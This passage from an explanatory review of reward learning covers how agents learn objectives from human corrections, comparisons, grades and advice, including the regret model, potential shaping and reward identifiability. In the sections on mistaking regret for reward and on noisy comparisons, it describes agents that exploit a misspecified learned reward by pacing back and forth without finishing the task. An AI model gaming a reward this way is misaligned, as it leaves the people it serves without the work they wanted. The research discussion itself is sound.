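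For the final comparison, Wang and Fitzgerald combined the point-by-point correction with the steady decline by learning a value function for each and averaging their scores for each possible goal. They compared this combination with the individual methods and with an adaptation of MILE, an earlier method in which people intervene when their own way would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do. The combination had the lowest error in goal inference and the second lowest in forecasting, after the steady decline. It did significantly better than the MILE adaptation and the peak and drop on both tasks, but its lead over the steady decline and the point-by-point correction in goal inference was not significant. It did about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

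They also shuffled the learned values in time before forecasting. This made the forecasts worse for every method except the point-by-point correction, so the order of the values carries information about when people step in.

This is good evidence that behaviour before a correction is worth learning from, but weaker evidence that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to people. A value trained to fall until the moment of intervention works like a countdown, so it should forecast interventions well even if people don't see the behaviour as getting steadily worse. The networks also learned from examples with known goals, which helps them find the features of a movement that indicate its goal. Every movement in the data ended in a correction, so the forecasts covered when someone would step in but not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to control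 a robot, so nobody knows whether they would reduce the number of corrections a teacher has to make.

The steady decline is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' idea of a limit, since the teacher's opinion could fall gradually and each step would still be good enough until that opinion dropped below the limit. With only the limit, a robot would treat all the steps before it as equally fine. The decline would let it detect that the steps were getting worse, but not when they became bad.

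### Reward collected or mistakes made

A comparison can also be misinterpreted, although it seems to leave less room for misunderstanding because the teacher sees both behaviours and picks one. The model that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that she compares the total reward collected in each clip. Suppose the robot is on bare floor, and it takes two steps towards the table in one clip and two steps away from it in the other. Each clip has a return of −2, so the model predicts that she will choose at random, but most people would surely pick the clip in which the robot heads for the table.

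Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare **regret**, which here means how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the state and action values for an agent that acts perfectly from then on. If nothing depends on chance, the sum simplifies to

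$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{return}(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

which takes into account where the clip leaves the agent. The two steps towards the table have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Putting these numbers into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the returns, with the lower regret preferred, gives a 98% chance that she picks the robot heading for the table.

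The two models give the same results if both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task without any luck, so the earlier probabilities for whole trips across the room stay the same. The models differ when clips are short or luck affects the outcome. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high return, but it also has a high regret because it was still a bad decision.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. They explained that each move of the van costs money, reaching its destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Participants drove the van themselves, then viewed 40 to 50 pairs of short clips and chose the clip they preferred in each pair. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

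| Model | Average loss on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret fits better, but not by much. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 to about 57%. Stronger evidence comes from pairs whose returns differed by the same amount. Among these, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed, which a model based on return alone can't explain.

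The choice of model also affected what the agent learned. With about 180 preferences or more, both models produced nearly optimal driving, but with fewer than 100, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the return model's results. Without that batch, the return model did worse than driving at random.

The regret model is demanding for the teacher, who has to recognise good decisions. The game was deliberately designed to make this difficult, so the model's better fit is not just due to an easy task.

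### Mistaking regret for reward

Software built on the assumption that people compare return has worked well, which needs explaining if they actually compare regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such software learns. The software fits a number to each step so that the sums explain people's choices. If the choices reflect regret, these numbers are approximately the optimal advantages, $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$. Optimal advantages measure each action against perfect play rather than against the agent's habits, so they are 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The software then uses them as rewards.

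This is harmless if the numbers are exact. On the bare floor, a step towards the table has an optimal advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An agent that collects these as rewards can get at most 0 in total, which it achieves by always taking the best step. The mistake can even speed up learning, because the agent finds out whether a step was good without waiting for its consequences.

The numbers are not exact in practice, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect an error that adds the same amount to every step, because it changes both sums equally. If that amount is 1.5, a step towards the table earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. The robot can then gain 1 each time it paces back and forth, so it never brings the cup. This is another positive reward cycle, even though the teacher's answers were all correct.

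The agent could avoid the problem by taking the action with the highest number at each step, as a TAMER agent does with predicted grades. Adding 1.5 to every number would then make no difference. In 1,080 simulated runs with teachers who compared regret, this approach and the mistaken one performed differently in only 75. In 73 of those, Knox and colleagues could predict which would do better from whether the task should end and whether the agent could gain reward by going in circles. They recommend including clips that continue after the task is over, with no further reward, which brings the highest number in each state closer to 0. They still warn against relying on the return model, because the agent can keep an arbitrary tendency to finish too early or never finish.

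### Teachers who are wrong about the world

The regret model also has a weakness. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out that the teacher can judge decisions only by what she believes about the world. Suppose the rug's owner thinks that a door on the left is open and offers a short cut to the table, so she prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. The door is actually locked, and if the robot assumes that she knows this, it has to conclude that she wants something on the left for its own sake.

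They suggest a third score for a clip, which they call the bootstrapped return:

$$\text{return}(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is the teacher's estimate, which may be wrong, of how well things will go after the clip ends. The agent learns the reward and $V$ together from her choices. It can then attribute her preference for the left to a high $V$ there, discard her $V$, and plan its route using the reward and its own knowledge of the door.

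Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separates goals from beliefs if some reward function represents what the teacher wants in the long run and her choices between clips match her preferences between the futures she imagines following them. They also assume that she doesn't expect any clip to affect the future permanently, which rules out a clip in which the robot breaks an irreplaceable cup. The method still recovers a suitable reward if she simply compares returns, and also if she compares regret, provided that she and the agent share correct beliefs.

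This fits the rug's owner better than the regret model does. If she has never thought of the robot cutting over the edge, she will misjudge how good its position is when a clip ends with it there, and the agent should attribute that mistake to her beliefs rather than her wishes.

### Asking a different question

A designer could also try to get people to answer in the way the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's return or regret, people's choices moved significantly towards whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. This shows only that people can be influenced, because a designer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.

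Training is more practical. Ten people learned to compare returns and ten learned to compare regret, and each group's choices then fitted the intended model significantly better than those of ten untrained people. The researchers repeated this with new groups, who trained on the delivery game but judged clips from a different one. Only the training in return carried over, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Yet the regret model fitted the untrained group's choices better than the return model fitted the choices of people trained to compare returns, which supports the claim that people lean towards regret by default.

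The easiest method is to reword the question. With nine people per version, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices towards return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them towards regret, but that shift could have been due to chance.

These groups are tiny, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues include some of the researchers who proposed the regret model. People in every experiment also learned the rewards beforehand, so the results may not apply to someone comparing clips by her own feelings about her rug. Rewording the question can also backfire. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping they would consider where the van ended up, including by luck.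 The only significant effect was to move people's choices towards the regret model, which leaves out luck.

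## How much of the objective each signal can reveal

An agent may be unable to identify a teacher's reward function even if it interprets every signal correctly and she will answer any number of questions. Two different reward functions can lead a teacher to give exactly the same feedback, and more feedback of the same kind won't distinguish them.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable after unlimited feedback of various kinds. They also asked whether this ambiguity matters, which depends on what the agent has to do. If a teacher who never errs says "take the edge", $w$ must be between 1 and 4. Repeating the advice doesn't narrow that range, but the robot doesn't need a narrower one as long as the room stays the same, because the edge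 is the best route for every $w$ between 1 and 4.

### Different rewards, same best actions

One way to change a reward function without changing the best policy is to choose any function $F$ that gives each state a number, and add

$$\gamma F(\text{next state}) - F(\text{state})$$

to the reward for every step. This is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that it preserves the best policy, whatever $F$ is, provided that $F$ is 0 in any state where the task ends.

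The proof sums the discounted extra rewards along a path. The first step adds $\gamma F(s_1) - F(s_0)$, and the second adds $\gamma^2 F(s_2) - \gamma F(s_1)$. The $F(s_1)$ terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state, so after $n$ steps only $\gamma^n F(s_n) - F(s_0)$ is left. As the path gets longer, the first term shrinks to 0, leaving $-F(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so every plan gains or loses the same amount.

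For example, suppose a robot can be in two places, at the door or at the table, and can either stay or walk to the other place. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, $F(\text{door}) = 0$ and $F(\text{table}) = 4$. The action values in the table assume that the robot acts perfectly after the first step:

| Where and what | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
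| At the door, stay | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At the door, walk to the table | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the table, stay | +2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| At the table, walk to the door | 0 | −4 | 0.5 | −3.5 |

The shaped reward for walking to the table, for instance, is $-1 + 0.5 \times 4 - 0 = 1$. The robot should walk to the table and stay there under both reward functions, even though they seem to describe different wishes. The original function penalises the walk by 1 and gives a reward of 2 for each step at the table, while the shaped one rewards the walk itself and gives nothing for being at the table. A teacher who only ever recommends the best action would give the same advice for both.

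### What remains open

The table below shows what Skalse and colleagues' results imply if the reward depends only on the state and the action. It assumes unlimited feedback, a robot that knows $\beta$, and a teacher who compares returns. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), the reward can be better identified if the teacher is modelled as comparing regret instead. A "clip" is any stretch of behaviour, while a "whole trip" begins where the task begins. Rewards for steps that can't happen are never determined.

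| Signal | What the agent learns | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Advice naming all the best actions in every state | which actions are best | any change that keeps the same actions best, including potential shaping |
| Noisily rational actions | how far each action falls short of the best one | potential shaping |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | the order of the clips | always the scale, and in some environments much more |
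| Noiseless comparisons of whole trips | the order of the trips | at least the scale, and shaping with the same $F$ at every starting point |
| Noisy comparisons of clips | the differences in return | nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trips | the differences in return | shaping with the same $F$ at every starting point |

Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two door-and-table rewards. If the teacher compares one step of walking to the table with one step of staying at the door, she prefers staying under the original reward (0 against −1) and walking under the shaped one (+1 against 0). If she compares only whole trips from the door, her answers are the same under both rewards, because $F(\text{door}) = 0$ and shaping leaves the return of every such trip unchanged.

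The environment determines how much of the reward noiseless comparisons can reveal. If only one step in a task can earn a reward, comparisons show that the reward is positive, but not whether it is 1 or 1,000. In another task, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, one action earns 1 and another earns 1.5. A clip with one step of the second action ties with a clip with two steps of the first, since $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. The tie reveals the ratio between the two rewards, so only their scale remains unknown.

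Knowing the order of all the routes might seem enough to choose well, but it can fail when luck is involved. A teacher who ranks the edge first, the detour second and the straight route last could have any $w$ between 2 and 4. Suppose someone polishes the floor, so that a robot aiming for the edge has an even chance of sliding onto the straight route. Its expected return is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-6 - w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-4 - 3w) = -5 - 2w$$

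The detour is still worth −10, so the robot should risk the edge if $w$ is below 2.5 and take the detour if $w$ is above 2.5. The teacher's ranking is consistent with both cases. She could show which one holds by comparing the gamble itself with the detour. Skalse and colleagues show that if she ranks all such gambles over whole trips, her answers determine the returns except for their scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what the robot should do.

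### Why a teacher's mistakes can help

It seems odd that noisy comparisons should reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that a teacher who follows the choice model errs more often when two options are close, so her error rate shows how far apart they are. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in returns gives

$$G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $P$ is how often she prefers $\xi_1$.

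The detour is worth $3w - 6$ more than the straight route. A teacher who never errs prefers it every time, whether $w$ is 2.1 or 100. A teacher with $w = 3$ and $\beta = 0.5$ prefers it in about 82% of her answers. The robot calculates $2 \times \log(0.82/0.18) \approx 3$ and solves $3w - 6 = 3$ to get $w = 3$.

The agent can find the reward for a single step by comparing a clip of that step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy comparisons of clips depends on such comparisons. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the constant added to the reward at each step, which can make the robot pace back and forth.

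The result also needs a lot of data. A teacher with $w = 5$ prefers the detour to the straight route 98.9% of the time, so there is about a one-in-three chance that she makes no mistakes in 100 answers. In that case, the robot can infer that the difference is large but can't put an upper limit on it. If it doesn't know $\beta$, it can't determine the scale of the reward either, because a more reliable teacher with weaker preferences would make mistakes just as often. As Skalse and colleagues stress, many other kinds of noise carry no information about how strong a preference is. If someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however different the clips are, their answers reveal only how they rank the clips.

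Biases can be informative as well. *Human irrationality* gives the example of drivers behind a slower car. Far-sighted drivers merge in the same way whether or not they like speed, so their behaviour doesn't reveal that preference. Short-sighted drivers start to overtake on the wrong side if they like speed and stay in their lane if they don't. In simulations on 20 small random tasks, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which a robot learned more from 30 steps of biased behaviour than from 30 steps of perfect behaviour. However, the robot knew exactly which bias the teacher had, and a robot with a wrong model of the teacher can make serious errors instead of learning more.

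How reliably people can tell two options apart also differs from how much they care about the difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes one pair of chatbot answers that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake, and another pair in which one answer contains dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so under the Bradley-Terry model the two improvements count as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, so the agent has no error rate for that pair.

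Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the teacher's preferred chatbot using only data on which of two answers to each question she prefers. When one chatbot fixes the spelling and another fixes the medical advice, these comparisons don't show which fix matters more to her. The slippery floor raises the same problem, because the robot has to weigh a gain in one outcome against a loss in another.

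One proposal is to ask people how much they would pay for the better of two answers. Five people did this for over 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better answer. A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts are not just noise, but the comparison favours the first model because only that model was trained to predict amounts. Nobody had to pay, so the amounts may not reflect what an improvement is worth to people.

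### What a grade reveals

A grade could be a number with a fixed scale, a verdict or an advantage, and each of these reveals a different amount.

**Exact scores for clips** reveal the whole objective, because a clip can be a single step, whose score is the reward for that step. If the teacher scores only whole trips, potential shaping with $F = 0$ at every starting point remains possible, because the shaping along the way cancels out in the trip's score.

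**Exact action values** also reveal the reward, provided the agent knows how the environment works and which policy the values assume. An action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the agent only has to subtract:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

In the two-place example, walking to the table has an action value of 1 and being at the table is worth 4, so the reward for the walk is $1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -1$. A teacher who uses TAMER's buttons to give exact action values would therefore reveal her reward function, although TAMER itself doesn't do this subtraction.

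**Verdicts** of right or wrong reveal no more than best-action advice. Once the teacher has judged every action in every state, the agent knows which actions are best, but not whether a wrong one wastes a little time or causes a disaster. For the door-and-table robot, both reward functions produce the same verdicts.

**Advantages** reveal how big a mistake is, but they can't distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. Shaping subtracts $F(s)$ from every action value in state $s$ and from the state value, so it cancels out of the advantage. Under both reward functions, staying at the door has an advantage of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, and leaving the table has an advantage of $-3.5$ ($0.5 - 4$ and $-3.5 - 0$).

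If rewards depend only on the state and the action, two reward functions with the same advantages can differ only by shaping. Let $F(s)$ be the difference between their state values, and shape the first reward with it. The state values now agree, so the action values do too. Since action values determine the reward, as we have just seen, the shaped first reward equals the second.

Noisily rational actions have the same ambiguity as advantages because the agent can calculate the advantages from how often a noisy teacher takes each action. In the choice model, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is $\beta$ times the difference in their advantages.

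### When the surroundings change

An agent that knows the right actions needs no other information as long as its environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the signals they studied would suffice for finding the best policy in a fixed environment, except for noiseless comparisons in some environments. Best-action advice is therefore often enough, even though it reveals little about the reward.

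The rug's owner has told her robot to take the edge, and then someone leaves a chair in the room. If the chair blocks the straight route, the edge is still the best choice. If it blocks the edge, the robot has to choose between the straight route and the detour. The detour is better only if $w$ is above 2, and her advice showed only that $w$ is between 1 and 4. A robot that copies her actions has no action to copy here, but one that knows $w = 3$ can calculate that the straight route scores −13 and the detour −10, and take the detour without asking her.

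An agent that has learned a shaped version of the real reward can fail when its environment changes. Suppose the door-and-table robot has learned the shaped rewards, and a chair now blocks the way, so trying to walk to the table leaves it at the door. Under the original reward, each attempt earns −1, so the robot should stay put. But the robot has learned a reward of +1 for walking to the table, which includes the value of arriving, so it keeps bumping into the chair even though it never arrives. Exact scores or noisy comparisons of short clips can rule out this mistake, but best-action advice, verdicts, advantages and noisily rational actions can't, because they fit both the shaped reward and the original.

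The ambiguity is worse if the reward depends on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. On the polished floor, aiming for the edge is worth −9 if the robot stays on course and −13 if it slides, which averages −11. Values of −22 for staying on course and 0 for sliding have the same average, so even exact action values don't reveal which pair is correct. If the robot then gets better wheels and slides only 10% of the time, the true average becomes −9.4, but the other pair gives −19.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the odds of an action's outcomes change, a reward learned from action values (or from anything calculated from them) could predict any average. This doesn't happen if the reward depends only on the state and the action, though potential shaping can still cause problems.

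Combining signals has limited benefit because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, most signals leave similar aspects of the objective undetermined in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a related limit for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Suppose all three routes in the rug room cross the same metal threshold once. The teacher's dislike of thresholds, however strong, lowers all three returns by the same amount, so no choice between the routes can reveal it. Her dislike starts to matter when the robot moves to a room where it could avoid the threshold. In general, even unlimited feedback in one environment can't reveal the weights on features that don't vary between the trajectories possible there.

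Larian and colleagues prove that, within a single environment, unlimited noiseless comparisons narrow the possible rewards further than corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops, except in special cases where they do equally well. This follows almost directly from how they define the signals. Each of the other three amounts to comparing only certain pairs of trajectories, such as two with the same starting point, while a comparison can involve any pair.

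The advantage over demonstrations disappears when the teacher has time for only a little feedback. With only five pieces of feedback in one of the small grid worlds tested, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration shows that the teacher prefers one behaviour to many alternatives.

Larian and colleagues also built an algorithm that first picks the layouts that would reveal the most about the reward, then the feedback to give in them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds with the same reward function but different layouts, holding out ten for the final test. With any of the four signals, the agent performed perfectly in those ten, but not when the same amount of feedback was spread at random. The algorithm needed four to seven layouts on average. However, the simulated teacher had access to the true reward and made no mistakes, and a person could not follow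 this procedure without already knowing that reward.

A robot in an ordinary home could ask about a feature instead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses cases where someone's demonstrations can make it seem that she doesn't care about a feature when she just wasn't thinking about it. The robot describes the feature in words and asks for a demonstration that takes it into account. In tests with people and a physical robot, asking this way led to rewards closer to what people wanted than other ways of asking did, though no way suited everyone.

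### Learning from someone who is still learning

So far, the teacher has known what is good for her, even if she sometimes made mistakes. But someone who has just moved into a house may still be learning which route she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without ever seeing the rewards she experiences.

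The first assumption is only that the learner is no-regret, meaning that the average gap between her rewards and those of the best policy shrinks towards 0 over time. The observer can then do nearly as well as she does by copying her last action in each state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total shortfall after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, the observer's is at most $f(T)$ plus the number of states.

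But the observer can't count on learning much else. Suppose the learner takes the edge from the first day and never tries anything else. She may love the edge and hate the other routes, or she may like all three equally. Either way, she has no regret and behaves the same, so no algorithm can tell which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating the whole reward function, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to time, so its average error never shrinks to 0.

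The outlook is better if she follows the noisy choice model and her estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. She then keeps taking worse routes now and then, and the observer can learn from how often she does. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of the time so far that she has chosen action $a$, the observer estimates

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log p_t(a) - \text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over all actions}\Big] + \text{constant}$$

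If she takes the edge 57% of the time, the detour 35% and the straight route 8%, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the observer infers that the edge is about 1 better than the detour and 4 better than the straight route, which is correct for $w = 3$. Her early choices were based on wrong estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If her own total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the bound on the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error still shrinks towards 0.

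With several states, the observer estimates action values, and the guarantee depends on which states the agent being observed visits. The bound weights the error in each state by the square root of the share of time the agent has spent there. A state with 1% of the agent's time has a weight of 0.1, so the observer could be badly wrong about it without violating the bound. The bound also gets looser if the agent rarely takes some actions. It covers the differences between action values in a state but assumes that the observer already knows their sum, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping.

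Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the observer could also match this learner's best action or her action probabilities in the long run. They acknowledge that the choice model is unrealistic too, since someone who followed it perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action and still choose worse ones at the rate the formula gives. They warn that without such an assumption, an observer may know only her best actions, which might not be much use in a different environment.

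## What happens when the signals are tested side by side

Real teachers react late, make mistakes and get bored, and they may do so more with one signal than with another. The theory of what each signal can reveal leaves this out because it assumes a teacher with unlimited patience. People have taught the same task with different signals in only a few experiments, most of them small. The larger comparisons use simulated teachers.

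### Grades against advice

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared the two signals in Mountain Car, a task where a car must rock between two hills to gain speed. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning took part, ten giving each signal. The researchers first taught all of them the best strategy, which is to keep accelerating in one direction until the car stops, then accelerate the other way.

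Each time the agent acted, the student had half a second to press one of two keys. In the first group, one key meant agreement with the agent's last action and added 1 to its reward, while the other meant disagreement and subtracted 1. In the second group, the keys told the agent to go left or right next, and it did. All students could also press neither key, and they could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when they were tired of teaching it.

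| Measure | Advice compared with grades | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of signals that were correct | almost twice as high | extremely small |
| Number of steps with a signal | more than twice as high | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with a signal | almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| How well the agent seemed to follow the student | higher | 0.115 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the signals made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant, and only the first two rows meet that standard. Bignold and colleagues set their limit at 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value in the last row, citing the small number of participants. The second row is the main support for their claim that advisers are willing to help for longer. But students' questionnaire answers about how they felt about the time they had spent did not differ significantly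 between the groups, and most students in both were content.

The difference in accuracy is much more convincing, and Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay explains it. Advice that arrives one step late is usually still right, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for a while, but a late grade applies to a different action from the one the student was judging.

Even a one-step delay can make many grades wrong. Suppose a grader never makes a mistake but is always one step late, and the agent chooses at random between going left, going right and coasting, only one of which is correct. Her grade is correct only if the action she judged and the action that gets the grade are both correct or both wrong, which has a probability of $\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3} = \frac{5}{9}$, or about 56%. The same delay would leave nearly all of an adviser's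 signals correct, so the gap between grader and adviser would be about as large as the one in the study.

But this requires almost every grade to be late. If reaction times were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, as Knox and Stone assumed for this task, three quarters of the grades would arrive in time, and accuracy would be about 89%. So the graders probably had another difficulty. Bignold and colleagues suggest that an adviser can follow a rule, while a grader has to assess each action the agent takes.

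The experiment was a hard test for grades. One of the main arguments for grading is that the teacher doesn't need to know the right answer, but everyone in this experiment knew it in advance. The agent also applied each grade only to its latest action, whereas TAMER spreads a grade over several recent actions to allow for delay. The graders were generous too, with 66% of their grades positive on average, and at least one student never gave a negative grade.

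The study doesn't show that advised agents learn faster, because it wasn't designed to measure that. It cites Griffith and colleagues' simulations of policy shaping for that claim, but the simulated teacher there gave every method votes of "right" or "wrong" and never recommended an action.

Krening and Feigh measured both the agents' learning and how people felt about it. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents, in random order, in the game with the radiation leak. For the agent that used policy shaping, people gave praise or criticism aloud in their own words, and software trained on film reviews classified their remarks as positive or negative. For the agent that used Newtonian action advice, they gave directions with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". Participants stopped training an agent when it was doing what they wanted or when they had had enough.

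People found the advised agent less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input, and better at doing the task as they intended. All five differences were significant. They also spent less time training it, and it collected more reward in fewer steps. The number of remarks they made did not differ significantly between the agents.

This is good evidence that people prefer Newtonian action advice to policy shaping, but weaker evidence that they prefer giving advice to giving grades. Both agents learned from the game's own reward in the same way, but the advised agent followed each piece of advice at once, while a grade only changed the probabilities of the policy-shaping agent's actions. Participants said they were frustrated when they felt powerless, couldn't tell why the agent did something, were given complicated instructions, or didn't get an immediate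 response from the agent. They did not mention training time or reward. An agent that visibly changed its behaviour after each grade might have frustrated them much less.

The software may also have put grades at a disadvantage, since it is easier to recognise four fixed words than to tell whether an arbitrary remark is praise. The players could see the whole map, so they could plan a route before speaking. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that a real teacher often has to advise the agent while still learning about its surroundings.

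Krening and Feigh compared the signals in simulations without the speech software. They specified the best direction for every square on the map. The simulated adviser gave that direction, while the simulated grader said "good" if the agent had taken it and "bad" if it hadn't. The agent that received grades 98% of the time learned more slowly than the one that received advice 20% of the time. This is partly because "bad" rules out one of four directions, while "left" rules out three. The advised agent also followed each piece of advice again whenever it returned to the same square.

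### How much work each signal is

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, studied the effort of teaching through several kinds of interaction, such as labelling data, giving rewards and punishments, demonstrating a task and criticising an attempt. They found that mental load and ease of use differed significantly between kinds, and they warn that both can affect the quality of the data people provide. If a signal is tiring to give, the teacher may therefore give fewer signals, and those she gives may be worse.

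Effort can also differ within a single category. Demonstrations and corrections are both action advice, but a demonstrator controls everything, while a corrector controls only the part that needs changing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* measured this difference with simulated drones.

That 2023 paper reports answers from eleven people, most of them familiar with AI and games. They rated correcting a policy as less mentally demanding, less rushed and less effortful than flying the drones themselves, and thought they performed better when correcting. Physical demand was the only measure that did not differ significantly.

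The same kind of signal can give different results depending on who decides when to give it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this with 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop. Each participant sorted crates by colour while a robot carried crates to and from the workstation, crossing the paths of two other robots. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumb up or down. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate delivered to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

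| | Robot asks | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of grades | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive grades | 93% | 78% |

Asking produced more grades, with no clear difference in mental load or time per answer. But the volunteered grades better reflected how safe people felt, as measured by a questionnaire afterwards. There was weaker evidence that they also tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the person. Someone can press the button right after a near miss, but by the time the robot asks, the last few seconds may have been fine.

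The design probably made the robot's questions look worse than necessary. They appeared just as a crate had been delivered successfully, which might have made people more inclined to approve. The robots also stopped automatically before a collision, so the distance was always "sufficient" in one sense. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They did not train a robot on the grades, so it is unknown whether five well-timed grades would teach it more than nine badly timed ones.

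### Six signals from a simulated teacher

A simulated teacher can answer thousands of questions, and the researchers know the reward function its answers are meant to reflect. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* used one to compare six signals in ten environments: six with a simulated body that had to move around, one with a robot arm, and three with driving tasks. The simulation produced 10,000 pieces of feedback for each signal, most of them about clips of up to 50 steps.

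| Signal | How the simulation produced it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | divided the range of returns into ten equal parts | to predict the rating |
| Comparison | chose the clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | to score that clip higher |
| Correction | had an expert program start from the same state, and kept its clip if it did better | to score the expert's clip above the original |
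| Demonstration | used the expert program's clips | to score them above random behaviour |
| Description | grouped similar situations and actions and gave each group's average reward | to predict that average |
| Comparison of descriptions | said which of two groups had the higher average reward | to score that group higher |

The researchers then trained agents on each reward model and measured their performance on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, but demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Other signals matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which challenges the common practice of collecting only comparisons. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the expert programs. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

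Descriptions succeed because each one gives the average reward in a small region, so 10,000 of them nearly specify the reward function. A person can't provide such descriptions, because she would have to put a number on thousands of averaged positions, speeds and motor commands. The researchers acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

The corrections were also better than most people could give, because they came from programs that had trained on the true reward, never got tired, and could take over from any state. A person who nudges a robot towards something acceptable provides weaker evidence. The results for corrections and demonstrations therefore show what an agent could learn from a skilled teacher, but little about what it would learn from an ordinary person using a joystick.

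The researchers also added errors of comparable size to every signal. In the two environments they show in most detail, ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than descriptions did. Moderate errors sometimes led to better agents, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors mostly affected nearly equal pairs, and that the reward model therefore learned mainly from clear differences.

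Comparing signals at equal noise isolates the effect of the signal, but people make more errors with some signals than with others. Participants in Ghosal and colleagues' study answered comparisons almost perfectly but gave poor demonstrations using controls that were hard to handle. The ranking of signals at equal noise could therefore be reversed for a particular teacher.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse agent

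In these tests, a high correlation between the learned reward and the true one did not reliably lead to a good agent. For a simulated humanoid, some reward models with a low correlation trained agents almost as good as the expert. The agents trained for Ant were disappointing even though the correlation was high.

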